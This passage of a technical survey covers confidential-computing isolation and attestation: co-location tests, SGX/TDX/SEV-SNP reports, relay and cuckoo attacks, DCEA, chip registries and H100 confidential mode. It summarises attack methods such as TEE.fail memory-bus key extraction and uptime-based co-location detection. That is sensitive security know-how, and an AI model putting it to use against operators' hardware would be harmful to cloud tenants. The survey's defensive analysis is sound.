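They argued that the frequency attack was impractical because no SGX processor could run its cores at different speeds. The Déjà Vu experiment seems to contradict this, since it ran two cores at different speeds. As a precaution, they proposed that the enclave recalibrate every 500 microseconds, their estimate of how long a frequency change takes. Chen and colleagues measured much faster changes, so the enclave might have to recalibrate more often.

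CloneBuster also relies on the cloud provider to describe the processor's cache layout honestly. It is designed to defend against an attacker who has taken over the operating system, not against the provider. The test machine had only one CPU chip. On a server with two, the host could hide a copy by running it on the other.

Even where it works, CloneBuster detects only copies of the same enclave. A spy program with different code need not fill the agreed cache sets, and the host can suspend the spy program during a test, as it could with HomeAlone.

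## What signed attestation reports reveal about placement

A host can disturb any test that depends on timing, but it can't forge a message authenticated with a key inside the processor. Such messages can therefore provide direct evidence of some facts about placement. The clearest example is SGX's local attestation, which proves that two enclaves are on the same machine.

### Local attestation

A remote attestation report ends in a signature that anyone can check. A local report can be checked by only one other enclave, and only on the machine that produced it. Suppose enclave A wants to prove to enclave B that they share a machine:

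1. B sends A a nonce and the hash that identifies B's code.
2. A executes an instruction that makes the processor write a report. The report contains the hash of A's code and up to 64 bytes of A's choice, where A puts the nonce.
3. The processor computes a short authentication tag over the report. The key for this tag depends on a secret inside the processor and on B's hash.
4. B asks its own processor for the key, recomputes the tag and compares the two.

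The processor gives this key only to an enclave with B's hash, and another machine would derive a different key. A matching tag therefore proves that A's report came from B's machine. The host carries the messages between A and B, but it cannot compute a tag. If the host delivers the report to a copy of B on another machine, the check fails.

Intel uses the same proof inside TDX attestation. Rezabek and colleagues explain that the enclave that signs guests' reports sends a local report containing a hash of its key to another enclave, which then certifies the key. Version 1.5 of the TDX module also lets one confidential VM check another's local report.

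On a server with two CPU chips, an enclave's threads can run on either chip, so both chips need the same keys. Local attestation therefore proves that two enclaves share a machine, but not that they share a chip. On any server, it reveals nothing about which cores they run on. It also requires both enclaves to take part, and a spy program can decline to produce a report, so local attestation cannot show that a tenant is alone.

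### Comparing chip identifiers

Two confidential VMs can also verify each other's remote reports, each with a fresh nonce, and then compare the hardware identifiers in them. Intel's identifier is the Protected Platform Identifier (PPID), which Rezabek and colleagues describe as unique to the CPU and available to every TDX guest. AMD's SEV-SNP reports have a 64-byte field for a chip identifier.

Matching identifiers mean the VMs are on the same hardware, unless someone relayed a report from another machine. A mismatch is harder to interpret on a server with two CPU chips, because the tenant has to know whether the identifier covers one chip or the whole server.

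A tenant might use this comparison to confirm that a service and its backup are on different machines. An attacker could also use it to find out which of its many rented VMs share a machine, so an operator has a legitimate reason to hide the identifiers.

On AMD machines, the host can tell the firmware to fill the chip identifier with zeros. Even then, a verifier can tell that two guests are on the same chip if their reports verify under the same Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, the chip-specific key that normally signs reports. To hide this as well, the operator can instead use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, which AMD provides to a cloud company for use on many chips.

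Intel's certificates create a similar problem for an operator who wants to hide the PPID, because each certificate covers a key derived from a particular processor and so identifies the platform. The operator could withhold the original reports from customers and run a service that checks them and returns only a verdict, but customers would then have to trust that service.

Masking removes the identifier from the report but does not let the host substitute a false one, because the signature covers the identifier. A tenant that needs the identifier can reject a report without it.

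In principle, customers who pay for dedicated machines could publish their chip identifiers and look for duplicates. This would expose an operator who sold the same machine twice, if both customers took part. The check would miss any other tenant who kept its identifier private, as well as the operator's own programs.

### Settings that limit sharing on AMD

SEV-SNP also lets a tenant set conditions on the machine, called the guest policy. The host submits this policy to AMD's firmware when it launches the VM, and the firmware refuses to launch the VM on a machine that does not meet it. The attestation report includes the policy, so if the host submits a weaker one than the tenant asked for, the tenant can see this and withhold its data.

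Several of the current settings affect what the tenant shares with others:

| Setting | What the tenant can require | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SMT | SMT is off | No other program can run on a sibling thread |
| Single socket | The guest runs on one CPU chip | The tenant has one chip to monitor instead of two |
| Migration | No migration agent can move the guest | The guest stays on the machine it started on |
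| CXL | Nothing is attached through CXL, a link for memory and devices | The guest's memory cannot be on a CXL device |
| Power readings | The processor's energy counters are off | The host cannot use them to infer the guest's activity |
| Ciphertext hiding | The host cannot read the guest's encrypted memory | The host cannot watch for changes in the encrypted data |
| Page swapping | The firmware will not move or swap out the guest's pages | The host loses one way to interfere with the guest's memory |

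The list is still growing. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* reached revision 1.57 in January 2025, and the page-swapping setting requires version 1.58 of the interface.

None of these settings reserves a core or a chip. With SMT off, nobody else can use the guest's core at the same time, but the hypervisor can run another customer's VM on that core immediately afterwards. The single-socket setting keeps the guest on one chip, but other customers' VMs can still share it. One cache test may not cover the whole chip because, as Juffinger and colleagues note, AMD divides the last-level cache among groups of cores. A tenant that monitors one part would miss a neighbour using another.

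AMD also has more precise controls for SMT. SMT Protection lets a guest run only while the sibling thread is idle. Enhanced SMT Protection, a newer alternative, lets the guest specify which of its virtual processors may share a core. If it works as documented, the processor would enforce the condition that HyperRace has to test with hundreds of data races. The tenant chooses these features in the protected page that holds a virtual processor's registers. The hash of the guest's initial state covers that page, so a verifier can confirm the choice. However, the processor has to support the feature, and the guest would still share the rest of the chip.

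### What Intel reports about SMT and sockets

TDX has no equivalent of AMD's policy on SMT or sockets. Rezabek and colleagues list report fields for the firmware version and the guest's software, owner and security attributes, including whether it can be migrated. None of these fields shows whether SMT is on or how many CPU chips the guest may use.

Intel's certificate for a server platform can include a flag that shows whether SMT is enabled, so a tenant can refuse to send data to a platform that has it on. SGX attestation on these servers uses the same kind of certificate, which narrows the gap that Chen and colleagues found in 2018, when an SGX report did not cover Hyper-Threading. AMD's report goes further and includes both the current SMT state and the tenant's policy.

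### Why reports do not list the neighbours

Even with these additions, Intel's and AMD's reports don't list the machine's other occupants. Kaiser suggests that customers identify who verifies each resource they share, and count any resource without a verifier as a remaining risk.

Adding a list of occupants to the attestation report would be difficult with current designs. AMD's security processor manages the launch of confidential VMs, and the TDX module does the same on Intel machines, so either could in principle count them. But ordinary VMs and the operator's own programs can start without going through these components, so a signed count would miss them. The host could also start another VM just after the count was signed.

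A complete list would also raise privacy problems, because it would tell each customer about the others. A tenant that wants exclusive hardware needs only a guarantee that nobody else can use it, and the hardware or firmware would have to enforce that guarantee.

### Recognising a machine by its clock

Two cooperating VMs can sometimes tell that they share a machine even if the operator masks its identifiers. Servers rarely start at exactly the same moment, so the time since a server started can identify it. A hypervisor could once hide this time by altering its guests' counters, but AMD's SecureTSC prevents that.

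Juffinger and colleagues built a protocol called TsCupid to compare the uptimes of many confidential VMs:

1. Each VM sends a central server its counter frequency and offset.
2. It reads the counter and sends the value. The server records its own time when the message arrives.
3. When the VM receives the network acknowledgement, it reads the counter again and sends the second value.
4. The server averages the two readings to estimate the counter's value at the moment the first message arrived. This assumes that messages take equally long in both directions.
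5. It converts all the readings to uptimes at the same moment, sorts them, and looks for VMs whose uptimes nearly match.

The conversion is simple:

uptime = (average reading − offset) ÷ frequency

Suppose one VM's counter runs at 2 GHz and its average reading is 20,000 billion. If the counter has no offset, the VM's machine has been running for 10,000 seconds. Two seconds later, another VM's 1 GHz counter reads 10,002 billion, which is 10,002 seconds. The first machine has also been running for 10,002 seconds by then, so the two VMs are probably on the same machine, despite their different counter frequencies.

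Uptimes from the same machine can differ slightly because its cores start their counters at slightly different times. The researchers measured differences of up to about 0.13 seconds, so they treated any two uptimes within 0.13 seconds of each other as a match.

They tested TsCupid on one AMD EPYC 7313P server running 16 confidential VMs, with the central server on the same local network. At the 0.13-second threshold, it correctly matched all the VMs in 100 experiments on a quiet network and 100 on a busy one. The paper's introduction states the success rate more cautiously, as above 99.56%.

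These figures measure how often TsCupid recognises VMs that share a machine. Public clouds did not yet offer SecureTSC, so the researchers estimated how often TsCupid would wrongly match VMs on different machines. They assumed a data centre with 10,000 suitable servers whose start times were spread randomly over a year. On average, one server would start about every 3,150 seconds, and the chance of another starting within 0.13 seconds would be about 0.004%. That gives about 0.4 false matches across the 10,000 servers. With 50,000 servers there would be about 10.6, few enough to check with slower tests such as memory-bus contention.

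The number of false matches depends heavily on the assumption about start times. If an operator restarted the same 10,000 servers at random moments during a single day, they would start 8.64 seconds apart on average, and the same calculation would give about 150 false matches. A restart also resets a machine's uptime, so this method, unlike a chip identifier, cannot recognise a machine over the long term.

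TsCupid is cheap to run because it compares every VM at once, while contention tests have to try them in pairs. In a data centre with 50,000 suitable servers, an attacker would need 264 VMs for a 50% chance that at least two shared a machine, or 480 for 90%. At Amazon's prices at the time, running 480 VMs for an hour cost about $50. These figures are for a cloud that spreads new VMs evenly, and uneven placement would make a match more likely.

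AMD acknowledged the finding but considered it outside SecureTSC's threat model. Juffinger and colleagues propose that AMD hide the counter's offset from guests and let the security processor manage it, so guests could no longer calculate the uptime. They also propose hiding one of the two values that reveal the machine's exact native frequency, because small differences in frequency can identify a processor too. They did not test Intel's equivalent trusted counter for TDX.

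If chip identifiers are missing, a tenant can use the clock instead, but only to compare its own VMs or those of willing partners.

### Enclaves on their own cores

A signed report could guarantee that a tenant has its cores to itself if the hardware and firmware it certifies did not allow sharing. Researchers have proposed several such designs. The tenant would check that the report came from a system that keeps other programs off its core, instead of testing the core for a spying program.

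van der Maas and Moore (2020), in *Protecting Enclaves from Intra-Core Side-Channel Attacks through Physical Isolation*, describe a system called Praesidio that adds small, simple cores to a processor just for enclaves. The operating system and ordinary applications stay on the fast cores. Each page of memory has a tag that identifies its owner, and hardware between the cores and the last-level cache blocks access by anyone else, apart from readers the owner has approved.

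A small trusted program, the management shim, starts and stops enclaves and handles their page faults, so the operating system cannot use those faults to observe the enclaves. The attestation report includes hashes of both the enclave and the shim. A verifier that recognises the shim's hash can tell that the enclave runs apart from the operating system.

Enclaves can still take turns on a secure core. The shim has to clear every trace of one enclave before it starts another, which is easier on a simple core. The operating system chooses which enclave runs on which core, but the shim carries out the switch.

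The researchers estimated the effects of adding small cores from published data on Apple's A12 phone chip, which has both large and small cores. Four more small cores would increase the chip's total area by about 2%, and programs would run about 3.7 times as slowly on them as on the large cores. That slowdown may be acceptable for handling keys, but it would be a serious drawback for a whole language-model server. The researchers ran Praesidio only in an instruction-level simulator, so its speed on real hardware is unknown.

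### Core Slicing

In *Core slicing*, Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023) give each tenant ordinary full-speed cores. They observe that large clouds already assign whole cores to most VMs, and that Amazon promises not to share those cores between customers. The hypervisor on such a machine mostly divides up the hardware, so they propose removing it from the tenants' cores.

Each tenant gets a slice of the machine, consisting of fixed cores, memory and virtual devices. To start a slice:

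1. Management software on a separate core chooses the hardware.
2. A small trusted program, the slicevisor, checks that no other slice is using any of it.
3. The slicevisor resets the chosen cores, which forces each of them to run a trusted loader.
4. The loader sets registers that limit which memory the core can access and which cores it can interrupt, then locks them.
5. The tenant's operating system starts, with full control of its cores.

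The registers stay locked until another reset, which only the slicevisor can order. Even the tenant's most privileged software cannot unlock them. The slicevisor signs a report covering the slice's configuration, the loader and the tenant's software. The allocation cannot change until the slice ends, so the tenant does not have to repeat a co-location test after every interruption.

In return, the operator cannot move a running slice to another machine, and each slice needs large unbroken regions of memory. Zhou and colleagues checked the memory restriction against two months of records from a Microsoft Azure cluster, with more than 750,000 VM starts and stops. If each slice needed a single region, fewer than 0.3% of VMs would have failed to start for lack of one. With up to three regions per slice, none would have failed.

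The additional hardware is modest. On a small RISC-V processor (an open design), doubling the number of memory-limit registers added 3% to the circuitry, and resets for individual cores added another 1.7%. In tests on an Intel machine, slices ran as fast as an undivided server, while conventional VMs were up to 12% slower on memory-intensive programs.

The researchers used the Intel prototype only to measure performance, and it did not isolate the slices. A RISC-V board could enforce the memory limits but could not reset one core at a time, so its secure slices had to be set up when the board started and lasted until it restarted. The researchers tested secure resets of individual cores only in an emulator.

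### Exclusive cores through firmware

Castes and Baumann (2024), in *Sharing is leaking*, aim for a similar guarantee without new hardware. They modify the trusted firmware that already controls entry to confidential VMs on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. It ties each virtual processor to one physical core from its first run until the VM ends, and rejects attempts to run it elsewhere. When the guest needs the hypervisor, the firmware passes the request through shared memory to a hypervisor on another core. The attestation report includes a hash of the firmware, so a tenant can check that it is the version that enforces this rule.

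The operator has to set aside at least one core for the hypervisor, though a single core could serve as many as 63 guest cores in a processor-intensive benchmark. When each system had 16 cores in total, a database handled about 10% more simple requests per second than on a conventional VM, even though its guest had one core fewer. Network traffic through a software-emulated device had up to twice the latency and 30% to 70% less throughput. Arm servers with the confidential-computing hardware were not yet available, so these measurements come from a version without protection against the host.

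Intel's TDX has a similar firmware layer, but the processor loads only modules signed by Intel, so only Intel could add the feature. AMD's design is harder to adapt because the untrusted hypervisor regains control of the guest's core whenever the guest exits.

Exclusive cores would remove most of the known processor leaks. Of more than 30 vulnerabilities that Castes and Baumann reviewed, only CrossTalk leaked data between cores seriously enough to prompt a security advisory and action by cloud providers. The designs do not automatically separate the last-level cache, the memory controller or the power supply. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by having a program in a second slice constantly access memory. When the slices shared a cache, this slowed one benchmark by almost 50%. Dividing the cache between the slices reduced the slowdown to below 5%, but some remained because both slices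 still used the same memory controller.

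## Proving that the attested chip is in the expected machine and building

In a relay attack, the host returns another machine's attestation report. To rule this out, the tenant needs evidence linking the chip to a particular machine and the machine to a particular building.

### The cuckoo attack

In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), Parno described this relay attack for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM has registers, called Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), that record which software has started. A program cannot overwrite a PCR. It can only add to it:

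new value = hash(old value, hash of the program being loaded)

The TPM can sign these values together with a verifier's nonce, and its manufacturer certifies that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM. But the certificate does not show which computer contains that TPM.

In Parno's example, a user called Alice has a phone she trusts and wants to know whether a PC is safe to use:

1. The phone sends the PC a nonce for its TPM.
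2. Malware on the PC forwards the nonce to a machine that the attacker owns.
3. That machine has loaded only approved software, so its TPM signs a report with the expected values.
4. The malware returns the report to the phone, which finds a genuine TPM, a valid signature and the right nonce.
5. Alice trusts the PC and types in her password, which the malware records.

Parno called this a cuckoo attack. The attacker does not have to forge anything.

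With a cloud TEE, the last step is different because the tenant encrypts its data for the attested program alone, so malware on the rented machine can't read it. However, the data ends up in a TEE on a machine in the attacker's possession, where the attacker can tamper with the hardware.

Parno also expressed the problem in formal logic and traced it to the assumption that a computer correctly reports which TPM it contains. He proposed replacing this assumption with either a direct hardware connection between the verifier and the TPM or a trusted person's statement of which TPM is in which computer. For example, a manufacturer could print a hash of the TPM's identity on the case as a barcode. A cloud customer can't photograph a barcode on the server, but newer proposals similarly rely on either a trusted device attached to the machine or a signed statement from an organisation that controls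 it.

### Extracting keys for less than $1,000

The cheap physical attacks of 2025 made relay attacks more dangerous. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment that could observe a server's memory traffic. They built theirs for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts.

To carry out TEE.fail, an attacker needs control of the operating system kernel and physical access to the server, to insert a device between a memory module and its slot. An operator has both. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a three-minute attack. According to SecurityWeek, the similar WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked only on older DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on DDR5 and so affects the latest TDX and SEV-SNP servers.

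All of these servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can recognise repeated values without decrypting them and use the pattern to work out a key. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the encryption through a microcode update.

On an Intel server with a fully trusted, up-to-date status, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies the platform's attestation keys. They could then sign valid reports for programs running outside any TEE. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a confidential VM even though the processor hid the VM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor and the VM's software was written so that its running time did not depend on secrets.

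An operator with a stolen key can forge reports, so it no longer has to relay anything to a genuine TEE. Networks that accept any machine with a valid report are particularly vulnerable. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator in BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, could steal configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

But a stolen key lets the attacker impersonate only the chip it came from, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that chip's identifier (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The attacker can invent the software hashes but not the chip identifier, so a verifier with a list of acceptable chips can still reject the report if that chip is not on the list.

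### Distance bounding

A verifier can also try to detect a relay by timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second, so a fast reply must come from nearby. This method is called distance bounding. If T is the round-trip time and t is the shortest time the chip could need to compute its reply, then

maximum distance = speed of light × (T − t) ÷ 2

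If t is zero, a round trip of 1 microsecond limits the distance to 150 metres, and one of 1 millisecond limits it to 150 km. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because the chip or the network may be slow.

Slow cryptography makes the limit much less useful. Parno noted that TPMs took half a second or more to sign a report, and that the time varied considerably. Light could circle the earth almost four times in half a second. When Rezabek and colleagues measured a hardware TPM, it still took about 0.55 seconds to produce a signed report. In a distance-bounding protocol, the two sides can avoid this delay by agreeing on secret values first and then timing very short exchanges that need almost no computation.

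Even with an instant reply, internet timing cannot distinguish one rack from another. If one rack is 10 metres farther away than another, its signal travels an extra 20 metres on the round trip. This takes about 67 nanoseconds at the speed of light, or about 100 in optical fibre. Delays in routers and operating systems vary by much more, and the host can add further delays. A round trip of 1 millisecond could show that a chip is within 150 km of the verifier, but this area might contain both the data centre and the attacker's garage.

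*Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025), by the Ethereum research and development organisation Flashbots, considers both rough location estimates and cryptographic links to hardware that a cloud provider is known to operate. Rezabek and colleagues, several of whom work at Flashbots, chose the cryptographic approach. They argued that network timing is too noisy, and that GPS or mobile-phone signals would require extra hardware and might not be precise enough.

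Stolen keys are a more basic problem for distance bounding, because it shows only that something nearby has the key. Parno observed that an attacker who extracts a TPM's key can give it to malware on the user's computer. The malware can then imitate the TPM without contacting another machine, so even an exact time limit would not expose it.

### ProximiTEE

Timing is more useful over a short cable than over the internet. *ProximiTEE* (Dhar et al., 2020) proposes attaching a small trusted device to a server. The device checks an enclave's attestation, then measures how quickly the enclave replies to a series of challenges. If the challenges are relayed to another machine, the extra trip should make the replies arrive later. The device repeats the check periodically, and the owner can revoke the enclave's access by unplugging the device.

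One reply isn't enough to decide whether the enclave is local, because ordinary activity on the server can delay it. A practical test therefore sends many challenges and accepts the enclave if most of the replies are on time. Suppose the device sends 50 challenges and requires at least 40 replies within the time limit. If a local enclave meets the limit 95% of the time, the chance that it fails the test is about 3 in 100,000. If a relayed enclave meets the limit as often as half the time, the chance that it passes is about 1 in 84,000.

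These figures are hypothetical and assume that the delays are independent. An attacker with a consistently fast link would do much better, so the device's time limit has to be shorter than the delay of the fastest relay an attacker could build. A limit based on the speed of an ordinary network connection would not be safe.

Dhar and colleagues also considered an attacker who uses leaked attestation keys to imitate an enclave on the server itself, which timing alone cannot detect. Their second design boots the server from the attached device, so that malware is not running when the verification begins. Kostiainen, Dhar and Capkun argue more generally in *Dedicated Security Chips in the Age of Secure Enclaves* (2020) that special-purpose chips can improve the security of enclaves.

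A cloud tenant would need someone trustworthy to attach the device to the right server. The provider could do it, but the tenant would then rely on the provider's account of where the server is. An operator could also move the server and the device together to another building without changing the timing.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a design by Rezabek and colleagues, uses TPMs instead of a new device. It combines a confidential VM's attestation report with a TPM report, and requires the cloud provider to certify the TPM. The chip maker confirms that the TEE is genuine, and the provider confirms that the TPM is in one of its data centres.

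DCEA relies on the provider to secure its buildings and issue correct certificates, but not to run honest software. It has one version for managed VMs, where the provider runs the hypervisor, and another for bare-metal servers, where someone else installs the hypervisor on a server in the provider's data centre.

Managed VMs normally use a virtual TPM, which is software that behaves like the hardware chip. For a TDX guest, the check works as follows:

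1. The verifier sends a nonce to the guest.
2. The guest obtains a signed TDX report and a signed report from its virtual TPM, both containing the nonce.
3. The verifier, or the guest itself, compares the measurements in the two reports. Both cover the guest's virtual firmware, its settings, the operating system kernel and the software loaded later.
4. The verifier follows the virtual TPM's certificate back to the provider.

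The host cannot alter the measurements in the TDX report, so a TPM report about different software will not match them. But the provider controls both the virtual TPM and the certificates. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this version depends on the provider operating its systems honestly.

The bare-metal version treats the hypervisor and the rest of the host software as hostile and relies on the server's hardware TPM:

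1. When the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM software and a small attestation program, and records the results in two PCRs of the hardware TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those PCRs contain the approved values.
3. The hardware TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key.
4. The guest puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX report.
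5. The verifier checks the nonces, signatures, key hashes and measurements, along with the provider's certificate for the hardware TPM.

DCEA is mainly designed to stop a "mix-and-match" relay attack. The operator runs the confidential VM on a machine in its own building but forwards the TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. The verifier receives a genuine TDX report from the operator's machine and a genuine TPM report from the cloud server. If it checks only signatures and nonces, it accepts the pair.

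In DCEA, the key hash in the TDX report must match the key that signed the TPM report. Comparing only measurements would not be enough, because two servers with the same software produce the same values. The operator could also forward the guest's TPM requests to the cloud server, so that the guest includes the cloud server's key hash in its report. To prevent this, the approved host software must refuse to provide a virtual TPM to guests on other machines. If the operator replaces that software, the PCRs change and the signing key stops working.

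### What the proof covers

Rezabek and colleagues give a formal proof using universal composability, a framework that compares a real protocol with an ideal version of it. Their ideal version is a TEE that can always prove it is running in the cloud. They construct a simulator that reproduces a hostile host's effects in the ideal version, including what happens when the host relays a TPM report. If no observer can distinguish the two versions, the real protocol is as secure as the ideal one.

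The proof shows that if a verifier accepts the combined evidence, the confidential VM and the virtual TPM are on the same physical machine. It assumes that the chips work as specified, that nobody can forge their signatures, and that the attacker's choice of which components to control is fixed in advance.

TEE.fail breaks the assumption about signatures. An attacker who has extracted an attestation key from a server in their garage could rent a confidential VM in the cloud, load the approved software and request a TPM report containing the verifier's nonce. The attacker could then use the extracted key to sign a false TDX report with the same nonce, matching measurements and the hash of the cloud VM's TPM key. The two reports would agree, even though the program receiving the verifier's data was running outside any TEE.

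The verifier could still detect the forgery by comparing the chip identifier with a list of the provider's chips, because the stolen key's certificate belongs to the server in the garage. Rezabek and colleagues mention this identifier as part of what makes a machine unique. Ideally, the verifier would also check that the chip and the TPM are in the same server.

### Cost and availability

Rezabek and colleagues measured each part of the process 500 times. The approximate average times were:

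| Step | Managed VM | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|
| Signed TPM report | 0.3 s (virtual TPM) | 0.55 s (hardware TPM) |
| TDX attestation | 0.05 s | 1.1 s |
| Comparison of measurements | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Total, one step after another | 0.55 s | 1.85 s |

The paper gives a total of about 0.6 seconds, which applies only to the managed case. The bare-metal total is three times as long, but would fall to about 1.3 seconds if the TPM report and TDX attestation ran at the same time. The comparison time comes from a similar task, so neither total is an end-to-end measurement. Either delay would be acceptable at the start of a session but too long for every request.

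Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five cloud providers Rezabek and colleagues surveyed, only Google offered full support for both versions with TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP measures a guest at launch but has no equivalent of TDX's registers for software loaded later, so DCEA would need changes to work with SEV-SNP. Arm's design has suitable registers, but the researchers found no commercial hardware that supported it.

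### Trusting the owner of the building

DCEA depends on the provider not attacking its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain from an attack. This argument is reasonable for a large public cloud with many customers, but weaker for a small operator with little reputation to lose, especially if one tenant's data is very valuable.

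The provider's employees may also have different incentives from the company. DCEA's threat model includes insiders with administrative access to the host but excludes hardware tampering. A technician who can open a server and who works with an administrator would have the physical and administrative access that TEE.fail requires, and the server's TPM certificate would remain valid.

DCEA's use of the certificate also assumes that nobody compromised the server before it reached the data centre, and that the provider erases the server's sensitive keys when the server leaves. If a provider sold an old server without erasing the keys or revoking the certificate, the new owner might be able to present the server as part of the provider's cloud.

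Even an accurate certificate may not give an exact location. A virtual TPM's certificate often identifies the cloud region and availability zone, but this information is supplied by the provider, not measured by the TPM. Some operators may prefer to hide these details from users. Rezabek and colleagues suggest having the guest compare the reports itself and reveal only whether they match, or using a zero-knowledge proof to show that the certificate belongs to an approved provider without revealing which one.

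### Registries and ownership certificates

If the verifier only needs to know who controls a server, it can use the chip identifier without a TPM. Flashbots reports that Google now has a public registry where a verifier can look up the identifier from a TDX report and check whether the chip belongs to Google. A report relayed from an attacker's machine, or signed with a key stolen from that machine, would fail this check.

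Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements use a similar method, in which the owner signs a certificate for each server. They support only SGX and TDX. Sakurai's TEE Anchor extends the idea to AMD and Arm, and lets any organisation issue certificates for its own machines. The organisation can revoke a certificate when it sells or retires a server, without waiting for the chip maker. In tests, TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to attestation on Intel servers.

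Sakurai criticises DCEA for adding the TPM's delay and its vulnerabilities, such as TPM-Fail, an attack that does not require physical access. The delay matters little if the check runs once per session. The vulnerabilities are a fair objection to using a TPM to prove location, but breaking the TPM would not give an attacker access to the confidential VM. Rezabek and colleagues say the tenant would still have the TEE's ordinary protection.

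DCEA is more complex, but it can also provide evidence about the host software. An ownership certificate remains valid even if an insider installs a modified hypervisor to spy on guests through side channels. The bare-metal version of DCEA would detect the change if the verifier knew which hypervisor to expect. The managed version provides less evidence, because tenants usually can't inspect the provider's software.

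Rezabek et al. (2026) also object that evidence from individual cloud providers differs from one provider to another, often does not cover bare-metal servers, and works poorly when the verifier, the operator and the hardware owner do not trust one another. The Proof of Cloud Alliance tries to address this with a shared registry of chips and their locations. According to Sakurai, several organisations manage the registry jointly, and adding a server requires evidence, such as a physical inspection, and then a majority vote. This is slower and more expensive than a company certifying its own servers, but it does not leave the decision to the company that benefits.

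Phala, a cloud company that uses TEEs, says that its customers can verify that their workloads run only on listed processors in verified data centres. This is the company's own description, and it does not show how thoroughly the data centres are inspected. A registry of processors can also become out of date if somebody moves a server after the inspection.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relays differently. One TEE encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key derived from the machine's hardware, and the application's TEE has to decrypt it. As with SGX's local attestation, decryption fails if the two TEEs are on different machines. This links the evidence to the machine running the application but not to a building, so an operator could pass the test by running both TEEs on one server in any building.

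### What location evidence says about other tenants

Neither the provider's certificate nor the chip identifier shows how many VMs are running on a server. In DCEA's managed version, the reports describe only the guest that requested them.

Rezabek and colleagues propose a public registry of virtual TPM keys, which could reveal some of a VM's neighbours. Each new confidential VM would register its own key, along with information about the platform. If a provider promised a server to one customer and ran a single confidential VM on it, the registry should show only one key for that server, so a second registered VM would be visible. Like a signed count of VMs, the registry would not show ordinary VMs or the operator's own programs.

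The bare-metal version could offer stronger evidence if the approved hypervisor were written to run only one guest. The verifier could inspect the hypervisor's code, then use the hardware TPM's measurements to confirm that the server had started it. Rezabek and colleagues do not propose this use. It would not be a complete guarantee, because the measurements describe the software that started and would not reveal an attacker who later exploited a hypervisor bug to run a spy program beside the guest.

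## How GPUs are assigned and attested in confidential computing

The reports and certificates described so far cover a CPU and the server around it. A language model runs mostly on a GPU, which has its own processors, memory, firmware and signing key, so a tenant needs separate evidence about the GPU. What that evidence must show depends on how the operator divides GPUs among customers.

### Six ways to share or assign a GPU

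- Taking turns: the GPU runs one program for a short period, then switches to the next. This is also called time-slicing.
- Concurrent processes: NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs compute on the GPU at the same time.
- MIG: each of up to seven hardware partitions has its own multiprocessors and its own part of the cache and memory.
- Virtual GPUs: software on the host gives each VM something that looks like a GPU. In the common version, each VM has a fixed amount of device memory, and the VMs take turns on the multiprocessors. A virtual GPU can also run inside a MIG partition.
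- Whole-GPU passthrough: one VM controls the entire GPU, while other VMs may use other GPUs in the same server.
- Whole-machine assignment: one customer has the server's CPUs and all its GPUs.

The table shows what two customers would still have in common under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Compute units | Caches | Device memory | Address translation | Driver | Links and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
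| Taking turns | Shared in turn | Shared | Shared, with separate address spaces | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Concurrent processes | Shared at the same time | Shared | Shared, with separate address spaces | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| MIG | Separate | Separate | Separate | Partly shared | Shared, or one per VM above common host software | Shared |
| Virtual GPU, taking turns | Shared in turn | Shared | Fixed part for each VM | Shared | One per VM, above common host software | Shared |
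| Whole GPU | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate on the GPU | Separate | PCIe and NVLink switches, server power |
| Whole machine | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Network, building power, and NVLink switches in some racks |

Only the last two arrangements keep other customers out of the GPU itself. MIG comes close, but researchers have measured leaks between its partitions.

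A machine assigned entirely to one tenant can still contain the provider's equipment. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, the provider can run its own software on a separate network processor, BlueField-4. NVIDIA says that this processor controls all network traffic to and from the server, and that the tenant cannot see or change its settings.

### Starting a GPU in confidential mode

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. The mode requires a confidential VM on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, because the GPU driver has to run where the host cannot read its keys.

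Most of the GPU's firmware is closed, and NVIDIA's public descriptions omit many details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how confidential computing mode works on an H100. They modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, replaced some software libraries to observe the closed programs that call them, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

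Three small processors on the GPU do most of the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks firmware at start-up, the GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU, and a third, called SEC2, checks and decrypts what the VM sends. The GPU starts as follows:

1. The host's software selects confidential mode and resets the GPU. The setting has no effect until the reset.
2. The FSP checks its own firmware and starts. Some boards have an additional security chip that checks this firmware too.
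3. The driver in the confidential VM supplies firmware for the GSP. The FSP verifies NVIDIA's signature before it lets the GSP run this firmware.
4. The driver and the GSP agree on a secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for authenticating devices.
5. The VM requests the GPU's signed report and checks it.
6. The VM marks the GPU as ready. The driver accepts no work before then.

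The firmware in step 3 passes through memory that the host can change, but a changed copy would fail the signature check. The host also carries the messages in step 4, as it does all traffic on the PCIe link, but it does not obtain the secret.

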